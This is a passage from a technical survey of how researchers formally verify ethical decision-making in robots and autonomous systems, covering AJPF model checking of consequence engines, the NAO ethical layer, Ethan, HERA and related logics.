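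The two theorems also don't amount to the full claim that the engine picks the least harmful action. Suppose a faulty engine ignores the robot's safety whenever the human is going to be hurt anyway. If all four actions end in a collision with the human, and a₁ also sends the robot into the hole, this engine might select a₁, which is worse than the others. It would still satisfy the second theorem, because each alternative involves a human collision. The engine that Dennis and colleagues built doesn't make this mistake, since its second pass removes a₁, but the definition of the filter shows this, not the theorems. A complete property would require that whenever the engine selects a₁, every other action is either worse for the human, or equally bad for the human and no better for the robot. With only 16 possible predictions per action, the researchers could have expressed this property in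 the same language.

The theorems cover only cases where a₁ is the selected action. By symmetry they should apply to the other three, because the filter doesn't use an action's name. This too is an argument about the design, and it could fail if the code handled the first item in a list differently from the rest. In the notebook, Dennis listed equivalent checks for a₂, a₃ and a₄ as something the team might still need.

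Dennis and colleagues did not run more checks partly because of the time they took. The first property needed almost two hours. Adding a fifth action would multiply the number of combinations by 16, so at the same rate each property would take more than a day. The physical e-puck considered about 30 actions. With four possible outcomes for each action, there would be 2¹²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶. When they announced the paper, Dennis and colleagues called the work "only preliminary" and the setting of the second proof a very abstract scenario. That seems right, although the MCAPL Project, which maintains AJPF, still includes a "Declarative Ethical Governor" in its public code.

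### Priorities, context and later moves

The strict priority order made the engine easy to check, but it also limits what the engine can express. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that can avoid its own destruction only by moving "too close" to a human, which many people would accept. Suppose that being too close scores 1 for the human and destruction scores 10 for the robot. The engine filters by the human's score first, so it removes the action that scores 1, and the robot lets itself be destroyed to avoid a minor intrusion. Raising the robot's score to a million would change nothing. Lowering the human's score to 0 would save the robot, but then the engine would always treat crowding people as harmless. A weighted sum can balance a minor harm to a human against a large harm to the robot, so the researchers gave up some flexibility when they replaced it.

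The engine also scores an outcome the same in all circumstances, which Dennis and colleagues expect to be too simple for a robot in someone's home, where privacy may conflict with a duty to report something. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) proposed attaching a logical condition to each set of scores. In their example, a smart home decides whether to switch off a light. Saving electricity scores 1. Poor visibility scores −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. Switching off the light therefore scores −9 in the evening and 1 at night, and the program does it only if the total is above zero. Because each context has its own scores, a user could write a context that conflicts with something they care about. The researchers showed how to use model checking to verify that each context preserves the users' key values.

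Another limit is that the engine looks only one action ahead. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when an action may lead to a situation in which every later option is unethical. In their own grid example, no human is in danger when the robot moves to the far corner, so the filter does not rule out the move. One step later, human 2 may be beside the hole with the robot unable to help, even though the theorems about the engine still hold.

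Dennis listed reasoning over sequences of actions as an open question in her 2023 slides. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) wrote that most existing systems still pick whichever action looks best immediately. They tested a planning method on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and must either wait two hours for a delivery or steal some from a neighbour. In their model, waiting carries a 60% chance of death in each hour, so a program that looked only one hour ahead would put the risk of waiting at 60%, although the risk over both hours is 84%. The method also allows for disagreement between moral theories, for instance when one forbids stealing and another counts only the expected deaths. The method produces a plan, but Kolker and colleagues did not use a model checker to prove that their software always follows the method.

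In 2015 Dennis and colleagues had not yet run their verified engine on a physical robot. They planned to connect it to one through the Robot Operating System, widely used software for controlling robots, and to study how proofs and experiments could complement each other.

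## Can the software on a physical robot be verified?

The engine that AJPF checked in 2015 was a Java rewrite of the Python program that had driven the e-puck, so a mistake in the original could have gone unnoticed. To address this, Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision-making part of an ethical layer in Python, ran it on a NAO robot, and used a translator to turn the same code into a model that AJPF could check. They describe it as the first robot controller of this kind with formally verified ethical reasoning, and note that they demonstrated it in a simple laboratory scenario. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) wrote that there were no real-world ethical robots and that there probably wouldn't be for some years.

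### Four modules

The new ethical layer extends the one that Vanderelst and Winfield built for the NAO. It sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. Each candidate action is a task that involves walking to a particular place.

The simulation module runs the world model for each task. As in the earlier NAO layer, the simulated person walks straight towards some object and stops half a metre from the robot. She doesn't know which objects are dangerous. To work out where the person is going, the module extends her line of travel and picks the object closest to it. It assumes that the robot takes the shortest path and also stops half a metre from a person or a dangerous object. For each task, it reports five figures:

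- how close the person gets to danger
- how close the robot gets to danger
- how close the robot gets to its objective
- how long the robot would wait at a meeting point before the person arrived
- how far the robot would walk

The module passes these on separately instead of combining them into one desirability score.

The planner module adds new tasks only if every task that the controller proposes would bring the person too close to danger. It then picks three points on her predicted path. The first is the earliest point that the robot can reach before she does, and the other two are evenly spaced further along. Bremner and colleagues designed this method for their own arena. They acknowledge that it does not generalise well and that even there it is unlikely to find the best interception.

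The ethical decision module compares the tasks and selects one. The last module, an "ethical black box" modelled on an aircraft flight recorder, logs the positions, the tasks and their figures, the program's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison. The researchers used these logs to reconstruct the robot's decisions in their experiments. A log of single scores would have shown which task was selected, but not which ethical rule determined the choice.

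### Comparing two tasks

The decision module compares tasks in pairs, using four criteria in a fixed order. It moves to the next criterion only if the two tasks are equal on the current one.

1. The better task keeps the person further from danger.
2. If someone has given the robot an order, the better task takes it closer to where it was told to go.
3. The better task keeps the robot further from danger.
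4. If the person is close to danger, the better task is the one with the shorter walk. Otherwise it is the one with the longer wait.

The first three criteria follow Asimov's laws, which the team again used only as a test case. The fourth is a practical tie-breaker. A NAO may fall over when it walks, so a short walk is safer when there is little time. When there is more time, arriving early leaves a margin for errors in the prediction.

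Two tasks count as equal on a criterion if both are on the acceptable side of a threshold. This stops a small change in a sensor reading from changing what the robot does. In most of the experiments, the threshold was 1.5 m for both distances from danger and 0.5 m for the distance from the objective.

For example, suppose that object A is dangerous, object B is safe, and the person is walking towards A. The planner has added three interception points, i1, i2 and i3. The distances here are invented.

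| Task | Person's distance from danger | Robot's distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Go to B | 0.5 m | 1.8 m |
| Intercept at i1 | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |
| Intercept at i2 | 1.6 m | 1.1 m |
| Intercept at i3 | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |

Point i1 beats i3 on the first criterion because 1.9 m is above the 1.5 m threshold and 1.3 m is below it. It beats A and B for the same reason. Points i1 and i2 tie on this criterion because both distances are above the threshold, even though they differ by 30 cm. If nobody has given an order, the module then compares the danger to the robot itself. On that criterion both distances are below the threshold, so the module prefers the larger one and the robot goes to i1.

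Now suppose the person has told the robot to go to A. The second criterion then applies. Neither i1 nor i2 is within 0.5 m of A, so the robot chooses i2, which is closer. The robot still protects the person, but it lets her get 30 cm closer to the danger because of her order.

Bremner and colleagues point out that the robot's ethics therefore depend partly on the thresholds. If the person's threshold were 2 m instead of 1.5 m, i1 and i2 would no longer tie on the first criterion, and the robot would choose i1 with or without the order.

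### Five demonstrations

The first four demonstrations recreated the earlier NAO experiments, again with a second NAO as the proxy human. Object A was dangerous in all five demonstrations, and coming within a metre of it counted as being in danger. The 1.5 m threshold therefore left a half-metre margin for errors in the simulation. Four cameras tracked both robots. The ethical robot walked at about 4 cm a second, twice as fast as the proxy, and its ethical layer made a new decision about once a second.

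| Demonstration | Proxy human | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Stands still | A, no order | Went to B |
| 2. Obedience | Stands still | A, ordered | Went to A |
| 3. Save the human | Walks to A | B, no order | Intercepted the proxy, then went to B |
| 4. Save the human and obey | Walks to A | A, ordered | Intercepted the proxy, then went to A |
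| 5. Save the human, with tie-breakers | Walks to A | B, no order | Intercepted the proxy closer to A, then went to B |

The researchers switched off the tie-breakers for the first four trials. Each row describes one trial, which they call representative of several run with the same settings. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the layer can produce the right behaviour but not how often it fails. The arena never contained two proxies in danger at once, the situation that had made both earlier robots dither.

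In the third demonstration, the robot misjudged how long the walking would take and approached the proxy from the side rather than head-on. It still intercepted the proxy because the layer kept moving the target point as it made new predictions. In the fifth, the robot chose a later point, i2, where it expected a longer wait, and it met the proxy on its path. The researchers credit the extra waiting time and frequent replanning. But they had also reduced the danger thresholds to 1 m for this trial, because the arena was too small for the tie-breakers to work otherwise. With only one trial described for each setting, it is hard to say how much the tie-breaker helped.

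### From Python to AJPF

BDI agents are usually written in specialised languages that few roboticists know. Connecting such an agent to a robot controller written in another language can also introduce errors. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote BDIPython, a library for writing BDI agents inside ordinary Python programs.

The library keeps the agent's beliefs in a Python dictionary, a table that links names to values. According to the supplement by Bremner and colleagues, linking the name "danger_close" to the value 1 means that the agent believes danger is close. Linking "task" to a list of t1, t2 and t3 gives it three beliefs, one for each available task. Each rule consists of two Python functions, one that tests whether the rule applies and one that carries it out. The rule for ethical choices applies if one task beats every other task, and it stores the belief that this is the current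 task. The controller then carries out that task.

AJPF runs Java, so the team built a Java model of the cycle in which BDIPython updates its beliefs and applies its rules. They also wrote a parser that converts the rules into Java data structures. To make automatic conversion possible, they restricted what a rule may contain. The part that carries out a rule must be a sequence of steps without branches or loops, and a function that compares two tasks must be a series of nested "if" statements.

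The verification environment replaces the rest of the Python program. On the robot, the decision module calls a Python function that determines whether t1 is better than t2 for the person. The model contains no distances because the environment supplies the result of this comparison directly: t1 is better, t2 is better, or they are equal. AJPF explores all three possibilities.

As a result, the proof does not cover the thresholds or the functions that turn distances into answers. If a programmer typed "<" instead of ">" in one of these functions, the robot would prefer tasks that bring the person closer to danger, and AJPF would still report success. The accepted manuscript contains a similar mistake. In its formal definition of "better", the inequalities are reversed, so the task with the smaller distance from danger counts as better. The robot behaved correctly in the demonstrations, so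 the mistake is presumably only in the article.

A proof about a translated model is also weaker evidence than a proof about the running code, because the model may not match the code. Python has no official mathematical definition of what each statement does, although researchers have reconstructed one for large parts of the language. The team based their Java model on their own description of BDIPython's cycle and did not prove that the model always behaves like BDIPython. Agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, do not have this problem. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF checks the same Gwendolen code that the agent will run.

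Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that AJPF is slow because its method is meant for checking executable code, and that they accepted this slowness while checking only a model. Still, translating the engine automatically is clearly better for a programmer than rewriting it by hand, because she can run the parser again after changing a rule.

### Three laws as three formulas

The researchers wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. Let x ≺ₕ y mean that x is better than y for the person, x ≺ₒ y that x is better for carrying out the order, and x ≺ᵣ y that x is better for the robot's own safety. B current(t1) means that the agent believes t1 is the task it has selected, and P marks the result of a Python comparison. The article's prose then corresponds to these formulas:

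□(B current(t1) → ¬P(t2 ≺ₕ t1))

□((B current(t1) ∧ P(t2 ≺ₒ t1)) → P(t1 ≺ₕ t2))

□((B current(t1) ∧ P(t2 ≺ᵣ t1)) → (P(t1 ≺ₕ t2) ∨ P(t1 ≺ₒ t2)))

The first means that if the robot selected t1, t2 was not better for the person. The second means that the robot may select the less obedient task only if that task is better for the person. The third means that the robot may select the task that is more dangerous for itself only if that task is better for the person or for carrying out the order.

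Together, these three formulas are more complete than the two theorems about the 2015 engine, because they check every criterion except the tie-breaker. Suppose the robot selects t1 when it should have selected t2 on one of the first three criteria. If t2 was better for the person, the first formula is false. If the tasks were equal for the person and t2 was more obedient, the second is false. If they were equal on both and t2 was safer for the robot, the third is false.

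Two of the three formulas in the accepted manuscript do not match the prose. The first has t1 and t2 the wrong way round, so it would forbid the robot to select a task because it was better for the person. AJPF would have found a counterexample to this formula. The third swaps the person's danger with the robot's, so it applies only when the robot has selected t1 although t2 was better for the person. A correct program never does this, so the formula would be true but would not test the third law. Reading the symbol for "better" as "worse" repairs the first formula but breaks the second.

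These are probably errors in the write-up. Dennis and Fisher, describing the same verification in 2024, say the symbol means "preferable", and the result they report for the third law agrees with the original prose. Bremner and colleagues archived the verification files in February 2019, so readers can check which formulas AJPF was given. The MCAPL Project's public code still includes verification for BDIPython.

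With two tasks, AJPF proved the three properties in 43, 48 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer. The model had 1,192 states.

AJPF verified the version of the rules that applies when someone has given the robot an order, with the tie-breakers included. As the article describes them, none of the five demonstrations used exactly this set of rules. The robot had an order only in the second and fourth demonstrations, where the tie-breakers were off, and the tie-breakers were on only in the fifth, where there was no order.

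### Why the robot might select nothing

Adding a third task makes the search much larger because there are three pairs to compare instead of one. Each pair has three possible results on each of the first three criteria and two on the tie-breaker, which gives 54 combinations. Three pairs have 54³ = 157,464 combinations, before counting whether the person is close to danger. Bremner and colleagues stopped the three-task verification after a week.

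They also wanted to prove that the robot eventually selects some task:

◇(B current(t1) ∨ B current(t2) ∨ B current(t3))

This property matters because a program that never selected anything would satisfy the other three properties. But AJPF quickly found a counterexample. Finding one bad run can be fast even when checking every run is slow. The environment could return results in which t1 beats t2, t2 beats t3, and t3 beats t1. No task then beats both of the others, so the rule does not apply and the program selects nothing.

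Actual distances cannot go round in a circle. If the person is further from danger under t1 than under t2, and further under t2 than under t3, then she is further under t1 than under t3. The researchers therefore built a constrained environment, which leaves out combinations they assumed to be impossible. They made two assumptions:

- Each individual comparison is transitive: if t1 beats t2 and t2 beats t3, then t1 beats t3.
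- The overall comparison, with all the criteria combined, is also transitive, and two tasks never beat each other.

The second assumption doesn't follow from the first. Suppose t1 is better than t2 for the person's safety, and t3 is neither better nor worse than either. For obedience to the order, t2 is best, then t3, then t1. Each criterion is consistent by itself, but the overall comparison is circular because t1 beats t2 on safety, t2 beats t3 on obedience, and t3 beats t1 on obedience.

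On the robot, the thresholds should prevent this. If t3 counts as equal to both t1 and t2, all three must be above the threshold, so t1 and t2 also count as equal. In their supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the overall comparison is consistent as long as no two tasks ever have the same distance or time. They list removing this condition as further work.

If two tasks are equal on the first three criteria and require exactly the same amount of walking, neither beats the other, and the robot might fail to select either. The proofs do not cover such ties. Even in the environment that the researchers call unconstrained, walking distances and waiting times are assumed to always differ. Exact ties should be rare with measured distances, but they might be common in software that rounds its figures.

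With the constrained environment, AJPF proved all four properties for three tasks. The proof that the robot selects some task took about three days. The other results compare as follows.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

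The proof that some task is selected depends much more on its assumptions than the other three proofs do. The robot's own code computes the overall comparison, so the second assumption is partly about the program and not just about the world. Assuming that the code ranks the tasks consistently and that any two tasks always differ, there must be a best task, and AJPF confirms only that the rule finds it. The guarantee therefore depends on the informal proofs as much as on the model checker.

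The properties for the three laws do not logically need either assumption. A selected task has beaten every other task directly, whether or not the other results are consistent. For these properties, the assumptions only made the search small enough to finish. (A runtime monitor could also check some of the assumptions while the robot is working.)

### Are three tasks enough?

Bremner and colleagues state that the three-task case is enough to verify the layer, because the planner generates three tasks. But the planner adds its tasks to those the controller has already proposed. In the third demonstration, the robot compared five: A, B and the three interception points. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives 54¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, combinations, far too many for a tool that could not finish checking 157,464 in a week. The constrained environment would have fewer combinations, but three tasks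 already took about three days per property.

A different argument better supports their conclusion. The property for each law compares only two tasks at a time, and the rule requires the selected task to rank above every other. With a fourth or fifth task, the selected task must rank above more tasks, but how it compares with t2 does not change. So if the property holds with two tasks, it should hold with any number.

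The property that some task is selected depends on whether the results can go round in a circle. If one task in every pair beats the other, any circle of more than three tasks contains a circle of three, so ruling out circles of three rules out all of them. For example, suppose t1 beats t2, t2 beats t3, t3 beats t4 and t4 beats t1. If t3 beats t1, then t1, t2 and t3 form a circle. If t1 beats t3, then t1, t3 and t4 do.

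This argument applies to the rule as designed. Neither it nor the three-task proof would exclude an error in the code that appears only when the list has a fourth item.

The properties also do not check whether the program calls the planner when it should. If it did not, the robot would have only A and B to choose from. It would correctly select the better of the two while the person kept walking towards the danger, and all four properties would still be true.

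### Checking the code that runs

For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommended developing a model checker that works directly on Python code, or possibly adapting AJPF to Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java's virtual machine. *ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) presented a model checker for Python programs. The checker converts a program into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for input values that would violate a stated condition. The search is bounded, so it follows loops and repeated function calls only up to a limit. The tool gave the right verdict on all 85 of its test programs, taking about 30 milliseconds on average. It also found a division by zero in the published specification of how the Ethereum blockchain reaches consensus.

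This kind of tool could suit an ethical layer because each decision is a short calculation over a few tasks, so the limit need not leave anything out. The solver also handles numbers through formulas instead of trying them one at a time, so it might be able to check the functions that compare distances and apply the thresholds. The proof would then cover the most error-prone part of the NAO's decision module.

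The main difficulty is that a solver needs the type of each variable, which Python does not require programmers to declare. The features that Farias and colleagues listed in 2024 did not include dictionaries, which BDIPython uses to store its beliefs. By 2026 the tool could handle programs that pass functions around as values, according to the survey *ESBMC* (2026). But when it cannot work out a variable's type, it still has to approximate or reject that part of the program. It also translates Python into another form before checking it, so users must trust the translator too, though its developers have tested it on many different programs.

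The alternative is to write the decision-making part in a language that AJPF can check directly. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) did this for a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. It added a separate safety agent, written in Gwendolen, whose only rule is to stop if an obstacle is too close. AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. The agent stores this second belief itself, immediately after issuing the stop command, so the proof shows that the agent issues the command but not that the wheels stop.

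A small Python program still came between the safety agent and the wheels. It passed on driving commands from the navigation software, or replaced them with a speed of zero on the safety agent's command. Benjumea and colleagues modelled this program by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and verified the model, so even here part of the evidence concerned a model and not the code on the robot.

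For safety, the researchers required the robot to stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. AJPF's properties cannot express a time limit, so they proved only that the robot stops "eventually". They relied on tests to check that it stops immediately. They moved obstacles around while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within 5 cm.

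## How else can an ethical choice be proved correct?

An agent can receive plans that already list the moral concerns they might violate, and choose by comparing the lists instead of simulating its actions as a consequence engine does. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype of this kind for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). They called it Ethan and wrote it as an extension of Gwendolen so that AJPF could check it.

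### Ranking what a plan might violate

In normal flight, Ethan follows plans its programmers have supplied and does no ethical reasoning. The researchers assume these plans are ethical and that someone has verified that they obey the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots follow. Ethan reasons about ethics only when no supplied plan applies or the one it has tried isn't working. It then sends its goal and the relevant concerns to a separate planner, which returns new plans and labels each one with the concerns it risks violating.

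The prototype starts from four general concerns: not harming people, not harming animals, not damaging the aircraft and not damaging property. Which actions violate these concerns depends on the phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground, but nobody when it is in the air. Each phase therefore has its own ranked list of concrete concerns, with higher ranks for graver violations.

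The agent compares two plans one rank at a time, starting with the gravest. Let Vᵣ(p) be the number of concerns of rank r that plan p may violate. Then:

p is more ethical than q if Vᵣ(p) < Vᵣ(q) at the highest rank r where the two numbers differ.

If the numbers never differ, the plans are equally ethical. (The article's own definition contains a slip, because its first clause compares one plan's violations with themselves. The worked cases make the intended meaning clear.)

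In the first case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights run along both sides of it, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) |

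The agent turns left, because the gravest concern at risk there has rank 2. Going straight on would put only one concern at risk instead of two, but that one has rank 4. (These are the ranks in the article's text, which its code listing reverses.)

In the second case, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
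| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rules out the field with people at rank 5. The other two plans are equal at rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. Only the field with power lines has a violation there, so the agent lands on the road.

Small changes in wording can alter such an order. In her 2023 slides, Dennis describes a version in which, if two plans' worst violations are equally grave, the plan that violates fewer concerns in total ranks higher. Suppose two plans each violate a different concern of rank 4. The first also violates one of rank 3, and the second violates one of rank 2 and one of rank 1. The second plan ranks higher under the 2013 order because it violates nothing at rank 3. Under the version in the slides, the first ranks higher because it violates two concerns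 rather than three.

The ranking is as strict as the priority order in a consequence engine. Ethan also does not account for how likely or severe a violation is. A remote chance of hitting someone gets the same label as a near-certain one, so the aircraft might wreck a power line to avoid a negligible risk to a person.

### From one scenario to any set of plans

The team also used AJPF on a third case, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then produces three plans. Turning left would break the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks the same collision, breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2) and endangers objects on the ground (rank 3). In the researchers' scenario, the agent turns left, the intruder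 matches the turn, and the agent returns to base.

During model checking, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the plans might succeed or fail. Call the four concerns φ₁ (the turn-right rule), φ₂ (the 500-foot rule), φ₃ (objects on the ground) and φ₄ (other aircraft). The first property was:

□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄))

The first property is that if the selected plan violates φ₁, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one of the four concerns. The other three properties have the same form for φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, but each drops one more concern from the front of the list. AJPF proved each of the four in 21 to 25 seconds, on a model with 54 states.

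These properties don't capture the whole order. Suppose a faulty agent turned left and then tried the emergency landing before returning to base. The landing is worse because it risks everything that returning to base does and more. But the remaining plan, returning to base, violates φ₄, which is on all four lists, so the faulty agent would satisfy every property. Dennis and colleagues write that more properties of this kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. They call the verification preliminary and say that adding beliefs to a program only for verification is undesirable, since these could affect what the program does.

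Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, developed the prototype into a general framework. They showed that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In their later account of this work, Dennis and Fisher describe adding a fourth plan to the low-fuel case, landing in an empty field, which violates nothing. AJPF then checked every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

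Dennis also lists a more abstract check, similar to the second proof about the consequence engine, in which the plans have no names and AJPF tries every combination of violated concerns. The abstract check and the landing check can catch different mistakes. If a programmer ranked damage to property above harm to people, the abstract check would still succeed, because the agent would follow the bad ranking. In the landing case, the aircraft would choose the field with people over the empty road, and a property forbidding that choice would fail.

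### Labels instead of predictions

None of these checks covers the planner's labels, which serve the same purpose as the simulated predictions in a consequence engine. If the planner overlooks someone standing among the runway lights on the left, the agent will turn left and may hit her, even though all the proofs remain valid. The 2013 prototype had no real planner, and the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand.

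Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that the case studies for Ethan and similar systems either used very simple methods to interpret the situation or relied on an "oracle" that supplied the information in the right form. They also doubted that simulation could supply this information for every ethical concern. Simulation can predict a collision, but it is not an effective way to establish a risk to someone's autonomy, and it probably can't predict how private information will spread within a family.

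Ranked labels are still in use. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a short C program that compares actions in almost the same way, and proposes using it while training and running language models. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie without needing a written exception for saving a life. The program also has "hard" rules. An action that breaks one is ruled out whenever an alternative breaks none. If two actions have identical violations, the program reports that it cannot decide between them. Drechsler and Plump note that it also cannot determine whether a message is manipulative. Another component has to supply that label, and if the label is wrong, a formally correct decision may be wrong too.

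### Ethical principles as formulas

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots, uses a causal model of the situation to represent how a plan causes harm, whereas a label records only that it does. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe the model in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. It lists the available actions, their possible consequences, the causal links between them, what the agent intends, and a number for how good or bad each action or consequence is. Each ethical principle is a logical formula. A model checker tests whether the formula is true of a given action and reports which of the principle's conditions the action violates.

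One example is a care robot trying to get Mr Smith to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. In the model, the lie gives him a false belief, which motivates him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy. The false belief counts as −1, good health as +5 and poor health as −5.

HERA's utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total utility, so the robot should lie. The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, forbids the lie because it allows harm as a side effect of a good action but not as the means to a good end. HERA tests whether the false belief is a side effect or a means by setting it to "false" and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Mr Smith is then no longer motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. The false belief was therefore necessary for the good result, which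 makes it a means.

The same test gives a strange result when four people are in an overloaded boat that will sink unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. If the boat sinks, he drowns with the others. Because he dies either way, throwing him overboard does not count as causing his death under the test, and double effect permits it. This verdict follows from the definition of a cause, but the definition seems wrong for this case.

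HERA takes the causal model as given, and Lindner and colleagues describe having to build these models by hand as a limitation. As a partial remedy, they let a robot be uncertain about the values in a model and learn them from what people praise or punish. In one absurd example, the robot starts with no information about whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, it assigns an 80% probability to utilitarianism permitting the cake, but still a 20% probability to it permitting the killing.

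HERA's model checker checks one described situation, whereas AJPF checks every situation in its verification environment. A later system called Juno combined the two by rebuilding HERA inside the framework that contains AJPF. Dennis and Fisher used Juno to try to verify that a smart home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night, but found that it did not evacuate them in the dark. People needed the lights on to find their way out, but the lights had a small negative value because they use electricity, and the principle of double effect forbids using anything bad as a means.

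### Judging a whole plan

An action that looks bad by itself may be a necessary step towards something much better. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore extends this approach from single actions to plans with many steps. It also shows how hard it is for a computer to judge a plan under each principle.

They compared two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path.

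| Principle | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | What a computer must check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden | Each action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Best possible outcome (utilitarian) | Permitted | Permitted | Every outcome that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Every way of skipping some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
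| Asimov's first law | Forbidden | Forbidden | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |
| No harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | Every way of removing some of the effects | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | As for harm as a means, plus some easy conditions | co-NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows manageably, here in proportion to the length of the plan. For co-NP-complete problems, all known methods can take exponentially longer as the plan grows. PSPACE-complete problems, such as finding out whether a plan exists at all, are at least as hard.

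The "do no harm" principle is difficult to check because the computer may have to consider many combinations of skipped actions. A plan violates the principle if skipping some of its actions would have avoided a harm that is present at the end. For example, a robot might find a gas leak, close the valve and later open it again. Nothing is worse than when the robot arrived, but the gas would be off if it had skipped the last step, so the principle forbids the plan. Skipping one action at a time isn't always enough. In discussing harm as a means, Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that switches on a lamp and also lights a candle. Removing the light from either one leaves the room lit, so the computer has to consider removing both. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations of actions to skip.

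The consequence engines and the NAO's ethical layer avoid this search by comparing only a short list of actions, so a proof about them cannot rule out a better plan.

Choosing the least bad option is also different from deciding what is permissible. In this version of Asimov's first law, a plan may end in a harm only if no other plan could have prevented that harm. In both trolley cases someone dies whom another plan would have saved, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A robot that ranks its options would still choose one. But Lindner and colleagues note that a ranking like Ethan's does not distinguish between causing a harm and using it as a means. If the planner labelled pulling the lever and pushing the man with the same violation, Ethan would treat them as equally ethical.

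### Degrees of risk

Ethan, HERA and the plan-judging method all treat a statement such as "this person is in danger" as either true or false. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In its example, a patient refuses her medicine and a care robot must choose whether to accept her decision, try again later or try again now. The robot receives scores from 0 to 10 for the severity of her illness and for her mental condition. Fuzzy rules turn these scores into a level of risk, and further rules turn the risk into an action. Each rule has a "certainty factor" that expresses how confident the experts are in it.

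Dyoub and Lisi check the rules by converting them into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars stand for the rules that connect them. Markers move through the diagram as rules apply, and a computer can follow them to look for missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules. They found none of these errors in the medicine example, which has 12 simple rules. However, the search they describe starts only from mild illness and good mental condition, which is one of nine combinations of inputs.

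These checks test the structure of the rules, not whether the rules are good. The rules would still pass if someone swapped two of them, so that the robot accepted a refusal when the risk was high and insisted when it was low. Dyoub and Lisi therefore also compare the rules with a reference model that they expect experts in the field to provide. In the example, the comparison showed that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine.

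After adding that factor, they ran two tests. In the first, "severe illness" was true to degree 0.9 and "bad mental condition" to degree 0.8. The method multiplies the lower of the two by the rule's certainty factor, here 0.9, so "high risk" was true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The reference model required more than 0.7, so the rules passed. In the second test, "try again later" was true only to degree 0.64, and the model again required more than 0.7, so the rules failed. The comparison can find a disagreement with the experts, but two tests cannot show that there are no others. The result also depends on the experts' numbers, since the rules would have passed the second test if the required value had been 0.6.

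### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

In 2025, Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* applied deontic logic, the logic of obligation, to an unmanned aircraft taking off from an airport with obstacles, an example adapted from the Ethan work. The paper labels actions in advance as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For instance, the aircraft must move forward to take off if there is no obstacle, and must not turn right at a certain distance if an obstacle is there.

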